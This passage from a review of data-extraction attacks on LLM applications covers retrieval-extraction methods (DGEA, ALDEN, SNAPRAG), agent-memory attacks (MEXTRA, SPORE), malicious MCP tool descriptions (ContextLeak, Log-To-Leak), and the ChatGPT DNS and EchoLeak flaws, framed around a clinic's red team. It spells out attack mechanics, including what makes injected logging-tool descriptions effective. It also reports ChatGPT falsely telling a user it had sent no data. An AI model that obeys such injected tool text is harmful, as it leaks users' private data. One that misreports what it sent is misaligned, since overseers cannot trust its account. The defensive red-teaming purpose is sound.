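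DGEA had the best original score, but random embeddings overtook it when Qi and colleagues made the queries differ from one another. Much of DGEA's success may therefore come from sending varied queries rather than from tracking what it has already recovered. IKEA also gained 11 points from varied queries, more than DGEA did. Several of these attacks apparently repeated nearly the same queries even while moving away from every chunk they had recovered.

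DGEA scored high but did poorly in the tests by He and colleagues, most likely because they assume an attacker who doesn't know which embedding model the application uses. Qi and colleagues tested nine combinations of embedding models on the Enron emails, pairing a small, medium or large model for the attacker with one for the application. DGEA did well only when both used the same model, and its score fell sharply otherwise. IKEA and CopyBreak did about equally well either way, because their queries are in natural language and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings in any good model. An outsider normally doesn't know the application's model, but many applications use one of a few popular ones, so an attacker could guess.

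The clinic's red team can look up the embedding model, so it could run DGEA under ideal conditions. The result would apply to an attacker with inside knowledge, so the team should report it separately from black-box results.

IKEA reproduced much less of the retrieved text than the attacks that include a command. On a dataset of Vietnamese medical questions, word overlap between the replies and the retrieved text was 99 out of 100 for DGEA and 2 for IKEA. The scoring exaggerates the difference because it penalises blended answers, but IKEA's answers are paraphrases and would score low under any measure of copying. On Chinese medical dialogues, IKEA's retrieval score was 15.8, hardly better than the 15.0 for random tokens.

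How much private information attackers can extract also depends on how the developer stores documents. Of the three formats Qi and colleagues compared, fixed-length segments leaked the least private information per token, because cutting up a record separates related details and the segments' 20% overlap repeats text. Triplets, which record linked facts such as a patient, a relationship and a diagnosis, leaked much more per token than whole records because they leave out everything else. But triplets are short, so each query doesn't necessarily expose more than it would with whole records.

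### ALDEN estimates which topics the knowledge base holds

Topic-following attacks tend to keep asking about whatever they found first. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this by estimating how the whole knowledge base divides into topics. The attack uses a small helper model, Llama-3.2-1B, to write its questions.

1. ALDEN extracts keywords from each reply and groups similar ones together. Each group is a topic, and its weight is its share of all the keywords.
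2. It selects the topic with the largest weight, then adds others that are as far apart as possible in meaning.
3. The helper writes a candidate question for each selected topic.
4. ALDEN scores each candidate, adds a command to the best one and sends it.

The score balances a topic's apparent size against repetition:

score = topic weight × (1 − greatest overlap with an earlier query)

Overlap is the number of topics two queries share, divided by the number of topics that appear in either. Suppose blood tests have a weight of 0.30 at the clinic, but a candidate question about them has an overlap of 0.75 with one already sent. Its score is 0.30 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.075. A question about vaccinations, with a weight of 0.10 and no overlap, scores 0.10, so ALDEN sends that one.

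Lyu and colleagues also describe a decay rule that should favour neglected topics. As published, the rule multiplies every weight by the same factor, 1 + 0.9^t at round t, so it can't change the order of the topics. The variety in ALDEN's queries more likely comes from the spread-out topics and the penalty for overlap.

In the tests, each attack sent 250 queries to an application that retrieved three chunks at a time. The table gives the number of unique chunks recovered from medical dialogues when the attacker was not targeting specific content.

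| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 125 | 201 |
| PIDE | 237 | 332 |
| DGEA | 359 | 278 |
| RAG-Thief | 220 | 378 |
| Pirates of the RAG | 419 | 475 |
| ALDEN | 594 | 688 |

ALDEN recovered 42% more than Pirates of the RAG on Llama-2-7B and 45% more on GPT-4. The gap was wider when the attacker was looking for personal data such as phone numbers. ALDEN extracted 530 items through GPT-4, compared with 101 for the next best attack.

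Both of ALDEN's main ideas contributed to its results. In the search for personal data on Llama-2-7B, the full attack recovered 574 unique chunks, compared with 450 using only spread-out topics and 461 using only topic estimates. Lyu and colleagues also gave ALDEN the true distribution of topics, but this improved its results only slightly, which suggests that an attacker can learn enough about a collection's subjects from the replies.

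ALDEN's total on GPT-4 was 1,714, including repeats, but 250 queries at three chunks per query can retrieve at most 750 chunks. The total apparently counts something other than whole retrieved chunks, perhaps fragments, in which case some of the 688 unique ones may be parts of the same chunk. The counts give little indication of how much of the knowledge base was recovered. The medical dataset contains 200,000 dialogues, and if the application held all of them, 688 would be about 0.3%.

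### SNAPRAG alters recovered text without a helper model

The attacks that follow text or topics all need a helper model to write queries. SNAPRAG, by Coşğun and colleagues, replaces the helper with a search that swaps tokens in chunks it has already recovered. Like DGEA, it uses embeddings to move away from known text, but it starts from a real chunk and controls how far it moves. It computes the embeddings with its own model, which can differ from the target's.

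1. For each new chunk, the software first makes as many useful token swaps as it can within a limit of 300 steps. This trial shows how dissimilar to the original a variant can become.
2. It sets six levels of similarity between that lowest value and 0.93. If the trial reached 0.43, the levels would be 0.93, 0.83, 0.73, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.43.
3. It makes one variant for each level, starting with the most similar. Each new variant has to move away from the earlier variants as well as from the original.
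4. The attacker sends the most altered variants of all the chunks first, then the next most altered, and so on. The software skips any query that is nearly identical to one already sent.
5. The replies supply new chunks, and the process begins again.

The levels of alteration address the problem that He and colleagues found in DGEA. A slightly altered letter about heart disease should retrieve other letters about heart disease, while a heavily altered one may retrieve documents from a different part of the collection. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance how much alteration will work.

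Coşğun and colleagues tested SNAPRAG on five knowledge bases of 1,000 passages each. They counted a passage as recovered if its ROUGE-L score against the extracted text was above 50 out of 100, so the wording could differ considerably. The query limit was 2,000 for the first three knowledge bases and 1,000 for the last two. The final column shows how many queries random draws would need to recover half of the passages, calculated from the random baseline.

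| Knowledge base | Chunks per query | Recovered by SNAPRAG | Recovered by best rival | Queries to reach half, SNAPRAG | Queries to reach half, best rival | Queries to reach half, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 3 | 69.7% | 61.0% | 997 | 1,379 | 231 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 68.5% | 56.2% | 942 | 1,186 | 139 |
| Neural Bridge (mixed subjects) | 5 | 79.3% | 71.6% | 453 | 798 | 139 |
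| TREC-COVID (research on COVID-19) | 10 | 92.1% | 84.0% | 219 | 259 | 69 |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 10 | 96.9% | 77.0% | 208 | 411 | 69 |

SNAPRAG was ahead on all five targets. Coşğun and colleagues emphasise that it needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries to reach half of a knowledge base, but that figure compares it with Pirates of the RAG on SciDocs, where RAG-Thief performed much better than Pirates of the RAG. The best competing method on each target needed 1.18 to 1.98 times as many queries as SNAPRAG.

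Even so, SNAPRAG needed about three to seven times as many queries as random draws would. The main difficulty was finding unseen passages, and poor copying accounted for little of the gap. On Neural Bridge, Coşğun and colleagues gave the attack every retrieved passage directly, as if the model had copied perfectly, and it still needed 412 queries to reach half, compared with 453 normally.

The wording of the command also affected the comparison. When Coşğun and colleagues gave Pirates of the RAG the SNAPRAG command, it reached half of the Wikipedia collection in 855 queries instead of 1,671, while SNAPRAG needed 942. On Neural Bridge, the same change kept it from reaching half even after 10,000 queries. RAG-Thief improved on BioASQ with the new command but got much worse on Wikipedia. A red team therefore can't assume that the best command from one attack will work with the information from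 another.

Fewer queries didn't always mean a faster attack. On TREC-COVID, SNAPRAG took about 25 hours to recover half of the knowledge base, while RAG-Thief took about six, because SNAPRAG spends a long time preparing variants, many of which it never sends. Coşğun and colleagues also estimated that, at the prices of GPT-6 Astra, a current commercial model, the replies needed to recover half of a knowledge base would cost between $33 and $60. These estimates apply Astra's prices to token counts from much smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and don't show that the attack works on Astra. The operator of a free chat page, such as the clinic, would pay for the replies.

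### What 1,000 messages would recover at the clinic

The clinic's plan allows 1,000 messages for the knowledge base. SNAPRAG's results after 1,000 queries are a more realistic guide to how much the team would recover than the 98% that random draws would give. SNAPRAG recovered 50% of the passages when the application returned three at a time, and 51% and 71% in two results when it returned five. The clinic's application returns four, so the team might expect to recover between 50% and 70%, with a wide margin of error because the clinic's documents and model are different.

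The team had also planned to stop after 200 consecutive questions without a new chunk. With random draws, this would reliably indicate that almost nothing was left, because even with ten chunks still missing, the chance of such a run would be about 0.03%. But a real attack can stall while much of the collection is still missing. On BioASQ, RAG-Thief ran out of new queries and stopped after 350, having recovered only 16.5% of the collection. When one method stalls, the team should try another before concluding that it has found everything it can.

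Some chunks will probably still not have been retrieved. An outsider couldn't tell, but the clinic's logs record every retrieved chunk, so the colleague who keeps the original text can list the missing ones. For any that would do serious harm if leaked, such as the 30 letters about other patients, that colleague can write a question aimed directly at the chunk and check whether the model reproduces it. If it does, the earlier questions only missed the letter, and a patient who happens to ask about the same rare disorder could still receive it.

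## What can be extracted from agents, and by whom?

The clinic's assistant is a simple agent, an application in which the model can call tools, often several in a row, to finish a task. The application adds the result of each call to the context. For example, if a patient asks to move her appointment, the assistant searches the diary so the model can offer her a new time. If the search tool returned the whole day's diary instead of just the free slots, the context would contain other patients' names.

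### What agents add to the context, and how it gets out

Many agents get their tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that third parties supply many of these tools and their descriptions, so an outsider may have written part of the injected context.

Tool results are harder to predict than tool descriptions. Whatever a tool returns goes into the context, including an error message that contains a password. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found a risk of leaking private data in 1,317 of them (12.4%). Credentials such as keys made up 56% of the private items they identified in the servers' code. The 12.4% counts possible paths through the code rather than observed leaks, and it includes servers that only write secrets to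 a local log, which the model never sees.

An agent may also store past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. If all users share one memory, one user's request can end up in another user's context.

A chatbot that can only reply gives an attacker one exfiltration channel. An agent usually has several, most of which an attacker can use without being in the conversation.

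| Channel | How the text leaves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | It appears on the user's screen | The attacker, who is the user |
| Link | The link's address contains the text | A user who clicks the link |
| Image or other content loaded automatically | The application requests an address that contains the text | Nobody |
| Tool call | The text goes to whoever runs the tool | Nobody, unless the application asks for approval |
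| Code that the agent runs | The code contacts an outside computer | Nobody, unless the application blocks the contact |

### When the user is the attacker

An ordinary user can extract other users' queries from an agent's shared memory. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang et al., 2025) tests this with an attack called MEXTRA. Each record in the memory contains an earlier user's query and the agent's solution. The agent retrieves records much as RAG retrieves chunks, by comparing the new query with the stored ones. The attacker wants the stored queries, which in a medical agent may describe a patient.

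MEXTRA's prompts have two parts. The first identifies the text the attacker wants, because a general request to repeat the context may return tool descriptions or instructions instead. The second asks for the text in a form the agent can produce. An agent that shops on a website can only search and click, so the attacker has to get it to type the old queries into the search box.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 such prompts for each of two agents, EHRAgent and RAP. Both agents ran on GPT-4o and had 200 records in memory. One agent compared queries by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. The last row of the table gives the expected number of distinct records from 30 random retrievals, calculated as for a knowledge base.

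| | EHRAgent | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code | Shops on a simulated website |
| Measure of similarity | Edit distance | Cosine similarity of embeddings |
| Records retrieved per prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Distinct records retrieved | 55 | 27 |
| Distinct queries extracted | 50 (25% of the memory) | 26 (13% of the memory) |
| Distinct records expected from random retrieval | 91 | 73 |

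The agents disclosed nearly everything they retrieved, but different prompts kept retrieving the same records, which limited the attack, as with knowledge bases. Removing the second part of the prompt weakened the attack most on the shopping agent, which then disclosed only six queries. EHRAgent still disclosed 36 because its code can return text directly.

The measure of similarity made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues switched EHRAgent to cosine similarity, the number of extracted queries fell from 50 to 20. When they switched RAP to edit distance, the number rose from 26 to 46. This is probably because the 30 prompts all meant much the same thing but varied in length and wording, which changes edit distance much more than it changes an embedding.

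An attacker who knew how the agent compared queries could adapt prompts to that method. Wang and colleagues added varied product categories to 50 prompts, which raised the number of distinct records that RAP retrieved under cosine similarity from 35 to 84. The number of records it disclosed rose less. The extra words may have weakened the request, and a failed prompt also lost more records when no other prompt retrieved the same ones.

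EHRAgent disclosed 31 queries from a memory of 50 records (62%) and 59 from a memory of 500 (12%), so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a larger memory carries a higher risk holds for the number of queries extracted but not for their share. Agents also leaked more when they retrieved more records per prompt, and less when they ran on a weaker model. RAP on Llama 3 70B disclosed 17 queries, but it completed only 8% of its shopping tasks, compared with about 40% on GPT-4o.

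Neither agent kept a separate memory for each user. Wang and colleagues say that doing so would limit the attack, and the clinic's assistant is designed that way. A patient who used MEXTRA on it should recover only notes about herself. The red team should still try the attack with two test accounts, because the protection depends on the application always loading the right patient's notes.

### When a third party supplies a tool

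Separate memories don't protect a user if the attack runs inside that user's own session. Suppose the clinic adds a translation tool from a public registry. The tool's author can't open a patient's chat, but writes the tool description that the model reads, receives whatever the assistant sends to the tool, and controls what the tool returns.

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) presents SPORE, an attack that uses this position to extract a victim's long-term memory. SPORE leaves the command in the agent's short-term memory so that it doesn't interfere with the search. The tool's responses then contain only text that steers retrieval towards records SPORE hasn't reached. SPORE also stores instructions that restart the attack later, in case the platform limits the number of tool calls. It extracted 80.0% of the records when it could be triggered without limit and 47.0% with 20 triggers.

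**ContextLeak** targets the current conversation. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, list three conditions for such a theft:

1. The agent calls the malicious tool.
2. The agent includes its context in the arguments, the inputs it sends to the tool.
3. The tool's code passes those inputs to the attacker.

Earlier attacks concentrated on the first and third conditions. But a tool normally can't see the conversation, so its code can't steal the text unless the agent passes it to the tool. ContextLeak gives the tool a name and description that present it as a normal part of the work and the context as something it needs to do the job properly. The description contains no explicit instruction to leak anything.

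Jia and colleagues trained a model, Qwen-3-8B, to write these descriptions by trial and error on 800 simulated users. The training used this reward:

reward = 0 if the agent doesn't call the tool

reward = 1 + ½ × (similarity of the arguments to the context) + ½ × (similarity of their lengths) if it does

A tool scores about 1 if the agent calls it without passing on any context, and 2 if the agent passes it an exact copy. The model can therefore learn to get the tool called before it learns to get the context copied.

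They then tested whether the malicious tools could extract the user's question, the conversation history and the list of installed tools, using simulated users who were not in the attack's training data. The agents usually had only three to five legitimate tools. When an agent called the malicious tool, it copied the user's question almost exactly. The table gives the results for the other two targets. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the copying figures cover only cases where the agent called the tool.

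| Model running the agent | Called the tool (history) | Similarity of copied history | Called the tool (tool list) | Share of tool names copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, also used in training | 89% | 0.85 | 86% | 65% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 77% | 0.83 | 70% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 70% | 0.96 | 60% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 0.71 | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.90 | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 0.94 | 66% | 92% |
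| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 0.91 | 85% | 84% |

Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions better. The copying figures partly support this, but the calling figures show no clear pattern. GPT-5.1 called the tool much more often than GPT-4.1 when the target was the tool list, but about equally often when the target was the history.

A test on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a much lower rate. With 20 tools to choose from, the agent called the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases, and the text it then passed on had a similarity of 0.77. With only 100 cases, the true calling rate could plausibly be from 15% to 31%. The attack had been trained on a much smaller open model, so an attacker who trained against Claude Code might do better.

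All these tests assume that the victim has already installed the tool. They also cover only the first two conditions, because the tool's code was a harmless placeholder. The agents usually called the malicious tool before any legitimate tool had returned anything, so ContextLeak as tested would miss the appointment details that the clinic's diary sends back.

**Log-To-Leak** (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that collects text at the end of a task. A tool description leads the agent to make one extra call, after its last legitimate one, to a logging tool that the attacker controls. The attacker wants the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, the server's response, and the answer the agent is about to give. At the clinic, the server's response would include whatever the diary returned.

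The description names the logging tool, states when to call it, gives an official-sounding reason and presents the step as compulsory. On GPT-4o with GitHub tools, the best description that only named the tool produced the extra call in 12% of runs, while the best one with all four elements produced it in 67%. Stating when to make the call seems to matter most, since the other three elements without it produced the call in only 34% of runs.

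Hu and colleagues ran 555 requests across five MCP servers for software projects, maps, payments, market data and web browsing. They counted a success only if the agent made the logging call after its last legitimate call, and they scored the accuracy of the logged items separately. The ranges below show variation between servers.

| Model | Servers with valid results | Made the logging call | Items logged correctly in those calls |
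|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 63–86% | 82–95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 96–100% | 77–86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 85–95% | 80–94% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 100% | 94–96% |

GPT-5 scored 0% on the other two servers only because it couldn't produce valid tool calls there, so a red team would be wrong to report that score as resistance. Every exercise should therefore include a normal task to check that the agent works.

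In 16 of the 18 valid combinations of model and server, the agent's task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points. A user who got the right answer would therefore have little reason to suspect a leak. The exceptions were GPT-5 with the GitHub tools, where the rate fell by 22 points, and GPT-5 with the map tools, where it fell by 18.

The attack also worked in Cursor, a code editor, and in Claude Desktop. Hu and colleagues tried one configuration of each, so their results show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. The attack requires the user to enable the attacker's server and the application to allow the logging call without separate approval.

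These descriptions are hard to spot because legitimate ones also tell an agent when and how to call a tool. The four detectors that Jia and colleagues tried missed at least 97% of the ContextLeak descriptions. A detector that Hu and colleagues tried flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also 136 of 159 legitimate ones.

### Two flaws in commercial products

Researchers have also found ways to extract data from ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI and Microsoft have fixed the flaws.

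ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet traffic from that environment, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that it could still look up domain names, which is how a computer finds the numerical address of a website. A lookup passes the name along a chain of servers until it reaches one that answers for that domain. If the code writes stolen text into a name under a domain the attacker owns, the lookup delivers the text to the attacker.

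The attack needed a malicious instruction in the conversation. A user might paste one from a web page of supposedly useful prompts, or open a custom version of ChatGPT whose builder had put one in the hidden instructions. Check Point Research built a custom "personal doctor" to demonstrate the second method. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment.

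ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom version sends data to an outside service. In this case it did not ask, and when the user asked whether the file had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. A red team therefore can't rely on the agent's own account of what it sent.

OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it completed the fix on 20 February 2026, before the report came out on 30 March. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* that it is unknown whether anyone had used the flaw against real users.

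Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the Copilot flaw of that name, describes how an outsider's email could cause Copilot to read internal files and send their contents to the attacker's server. Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to paste or open anything. In a one-click attack, the stolen text is in a link's address, and the user sends it to the attacker by clicking the link.

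Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He argues that the danger comes from combining private data, text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The clinic's assistant has all three: patients' notes, referral letters from outside, and a messaging tool.

Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix that May (Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives both dates). The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

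The evidence for all four third-party attacks in this table is that researchers made them work, not that criminals used them.

| Case | What researchers demonstrated | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|
| ContextLeak | Agents passed their context to a harmless test tool | None reported in the study |
| Log-To-Leak | Agents sent test exchanges to the researchers' logging tool | None reported in the study |
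| ChatGPT flaw | The researchers' server received a patient's details from a demonstration chat | Unknown |
| EchoLeak | An email could make Copilot send out internal data | No evidence of any |

### Scoring access and exit separately

Reaching the data and getting it out can fail independently. In the ChatGPT case, access was easy because the user had uploaded the file, and the flaw was entirely in how the data could be sent out. In MEXTRA, the difficulty was reaching more of the data, since the agents readily disclosed whatever they retrieved but kept retrieving the same records.

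Measuring only how often agents call an attacker's tool can rank two attacks in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks, ToolHijacker and JudgeDeceiver, to steal the list of installed tools. Agents called ToolHijacker's tool 69% of the time and, when they did, passed on 29% of the tool names. They called JudgeDeceiver's tool 51% of the time and passed on 59% of the names. Across all users, ToolHijacker therefore obtained about 20% of the names and JudgeDeceiver about 30%.

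Delivery to the attacker also needs its own score. Suppose the clinic's red team plants a referral letter with hidden instructions and puts a canary in the test patient's memory, which is always in the context. The team asks 50 questions that might retrieve the letter, and runs its own server to stand in for the attacker's.

| Step | Runs that got this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
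| The application retrieves the letter | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| The assistant copies the canary into a link or tool call | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| The canary arrives at the team's server | 2 of 20 | 10% |

The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%. The assistant complied in half of the runs in which the letter reached it, but a network filter stopped most of the leaks, so the 4% figure alone would make the assistant seem more resistant than it is. If the clinic later added a tool whose traffic bypassed the filter, the rate could rise to 40% without any change to the model. Reporting only the 20 runs in which the assistant complied would also be misleading, because the attacker received nothing in 18 of them.

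To fill in the last row, the team has to record everything that leaves the test copy, including domain-name lookups and links the application loads automatically. It should also note which channel carried each canary, because closing one channel doesn't close the others.

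## Does it matter if a system prompt leaks?

When a canary reaches the red team's server, the team knows that text got out, but not whether the leak harmed anyone. Developers disagree about whether leaking a system prompt matters. OpenEvidence went to court over attempts to extract its prompt, whereas Anthropic publishes the prompts of its chat products. Some developers think a prompt should contain nothing that needs hiding, while others think the wording is valuable in itself or that knowing it makes the next attack easier.

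### The case against treating the prompt as a secret

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its 2025 top ten for LLM applications. The entry advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt exposes a password, or a rule that lets someone do what only an administrator should, the mistake was to put the password in the prompt or to have the model check permissions.

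Attackers who learn a transaction limit from a system prompt can get around it only if the model enforces it. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that attackers who learn the limit could bypass it. But if the bank's payment software rejects transactions over the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns only the limit, which the bank could have published in its terms.

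OWASP also argues that secrecy would not last, because attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching what it refuses.

The 2026 list has a broader entry, LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure, which according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* covers any hidden operational context. The argument about system prompts doesn't apply to all of that context. The clinic can take a password out of its system prompt and lose nothing, but the assistant can't answer a question about a patient's letter unless the letter is in its context.

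Several developers already publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their main chat products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Coding tools are more open, and *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) analysed the prompts of three of them, all from public files.

| Product | How outsiders can read the prompt | Length |
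|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | A text file in the open-source repository | 298 lines |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Open-source code that assembles the prompt | 245 lines |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Extraction from the published software package | 1,490 lines |

Outsiders who read a system prompt can find mistakes in it. In Claude Code's prompt, Mason found general instructions to always use a task-list tool and separate instructions never to use it when saving code changes. Language models that Mason used to review Gemini CLI's prompt flagged that the tool could lose saved preferences when it shortened a long conversation. Google separately reported and patched the symptom. The models produced 152 such findings across the three products, but Mason did not record a human verdict on each one, so the total is weak evidence of how many real faults there were.

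Published system prompts are weaker evidence that leaks are harmless than they seem, because companies choose what to publish. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes counted about 3,700 words (roughly 22,000 characters) in the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. The two leaked copies of the previous version's prompt were about five and eleven times as long. Much of the text that would help an attacker, such as tool descriptions, may therefore be missing from the official version.

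### The case for protecting the work

Li and colleagues consider system prompts a key part of a service's intellectual property and say that someone who steals one can copy the service at almost no cost. *Module 7*, a training page from the security vendor F5, compares a leak to disclosing a product's source code.

The best argument for this view is that prompts accumulate fixes. In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) describes finding many small corrections to particular problems in a leaked copy of the prompt, and wonders how Anthropic kept track of them all. Somebody had to notice, understand and fix the failure behind each correction. A competitor who copies the prompt gets the fixes without doing the testing.

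Even Anthropic doesn't publish all of its instructions for AI. *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report that the company's written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, but the report includes none of them.

How much a competitor gains from a leak depends on which model they use. OpenAI's Codex has a rule against mentioning goblins, trolls or raccoons unless they are relevant. OpenAI added it after users noticed an odd preoccupation with goblins, according to RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), an article from a German research centre. The rule is useless to a company whose model doesn't have that habit, but it could help one building a rival product on the same model.

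This may explain why the companies that publish their prompts mostly own their models. Anthropic can publish Claude's prompts because nobody else can offer Claude without paying Anthropic. A start-up that rents a model and adds a carefully tested prompt has much less left to sell once the prompt is public. The claim that copying costs almost nothing is still overstated, because even ExtraHerO, Li and colleagues' own attack, missed most of the structural keywords on GPT-4o, and a competitor would have to rebuild them.

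### Does a leaked prompt help the next attack?

OWASP describes a leak that could do further damage. An attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then writes a prompt injection to get around those rules. Li and colleagues tried to measure this kind of help with a score they call adversarial utility:

adversarial utility = success rate of a later attack with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

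The test used GPT-4o and the paper's 150 system prompts. The later attack was meant to make the chatbot print a fixed, harmless sentence. It succeeded in 13.33% of cases without an extracted prompt and in 76.67% with the text ExtraHerO had extracted, so the adversarial utility was 63.34 percentage points. The 6.0% gain in the paper's abstract is the difference between ExtraHerO and the best rival extraction method, T-GPS.

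| Source of the extracted prompt | Structural keywords recovered | Success of the later attack | Adversarial utility, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extracted prompt | – | 13.33% | – |
| Output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.67% | 27.34 |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.67% | 39.34 |
| Direct requests | 16.5% | 54.00% | 40.67 |
| RememberTheStart | 20.0% | 66.67% | 53.34 |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.67% | 57.34 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.9% | 76.67% | 63.34 |

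Output2prompt recovered almost none of the keywords, yet adding its text to the attack tripled the success rate, probably because Li and colleagues also changed the attack's wording. When they had no extracted prompt, they told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which models often refuse to do. When they added an extracted prompt, they asked the model to print the sentence as an acknowledgement of the text that followed. A fair comparison would have used the second wording with a system prompt from an unrelated application.

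Without that control, we can't attribute all 63 points to knowing the prompt. Perhaps 27 of them come from the new wording, since output2prompt's nearly useless text produced a gain that large. The other 36 are better evidence that knowing the prompt helps, because every extraction method used the same wording and the most accurate extraction helped the most. But the pattern is uneven, since T-GPS beat RememberTheStart with about half as many keywords. The test also doesn't reproduce OWASP's scenario, because a chatbot that prints a harmless sentence hasn't broken a rule about links or code.

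The test on agents shows more clearly how a leak could help an attacker. The attacker controls a web page and wants a visiting agent to abandon its task. An attacker who has extracted the agent's prompt can look up the action it uses to end a task and name that action on the page. Without the prompt, the attacker can only tell the agent to finish immediately. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 30.5%, but this again compares ExtraHerO with other extraction methods. They show the success rates only in a chart.

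The attack did worse on BrowserUse, one of the six agents, but the extracted text still described how that agent opens browser tabs. Li and colleagues could use this description to send the agent to a page of their choice. In both cases, the useful part of the leak was the name of something the agent could do.

### What assistants disclose when asked politely

Attackers can often learn what an assistant does without extracting its prompt. In 2026, Akamai, a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding such problems, sent simple questions to chatbots on more than 170 public websites. All the chatbots came from specialist suppliers, and Akamai expected them to be better protected than chatbots that companies build themselves.

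Questions about what the assistant could do succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 40% for questions about what it was not allowed to do. Typical answers to the latter mentioned internal systems, legal advice or other people's data. When Akamai asked whether the assistant could search documents or a knowledge base, 54% of attempts got an answer, and every answer was yes.

Akamai calls this reconnaissance and regards its figures as a lower bound, because it asked each question directly instead of building up to it over a conversation. But the 85% is hardly alarming, because a patient who asks the clinic's assistant what it can do should get an answer, and the clinic probably lists the same services on its website. Akamai also didn't attack the chatbots, so the study doesn't measure how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

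The results do support OWASP's point that users can learn an assistant's limits without seeing its prompt. A leak adds precise details. A patient learns little when an assistant says it can book appointments, but a leaked tool description gives the exact name and inputs of the booking function.

### What the public gains from leaks

Some people extract system prompts because they think users should be able to read them. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who is from Iceland and says he plays with AI as a hobby, has extracted the prompts of the most popular chatbots and posts them online. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine* puts the collection at about 250 files from 12 companies. In May 2026, Kevin Schaul of the *Washington Post* used it for *See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article*, which let readers change a system prompt and see how that affected the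 chatbot's answer.

The prompts Johnson obtained ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek account of the *Post* article. Many of the rules are dull, such as that Claude must never reproduce song lyrics and ChatGPT must avoid certain stock phrases. Others affect what people read about politics. After critics accused xAI's chatbot Grok of often basing its answers on Elon Musk's posts, its prompt gained a rule against relying on Musk's or xAI's opinions when a user asks for its personal view on a controversial subject.

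Hidden instructions can also change without notice. In May 2025, Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept claims of a "white genocide" as real. xAI apologised, reversed the change and blamed unauthorised modifications by an employee, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Users noticed because the answers were strange, and they would be much less likely to notice a subtle change.

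There is some evidence that a subtle instruction can influence people. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which human experts followed an agent's hidden preference 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lasser notes that the task had fairly low stakes and little to do with values, so the figure may not apply to a voter asking about an election.

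*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) combined user studies with an analysis of 1,309 real system prompts. In the user studies, 89% of participants wanted more transparency about system prompts and 79% wanted some control over them.

This is a good argument for disclosing the instructions that shape answers, but not for disclosing passwords. If the clinic's prompt told the assistant to steer patients towards tests they have to pay for, a leak would embarrass the clinic and help its patients. The argument also favours official publication over leaks, because readers of a leaked prompt can't be sure that the model didn't invent part of it. Leaks can still help people check whether the official version is complete.

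### Which contents make a leak serious?

The harm depends on what the prompt contains and on what protects the application once an attacker has read it.

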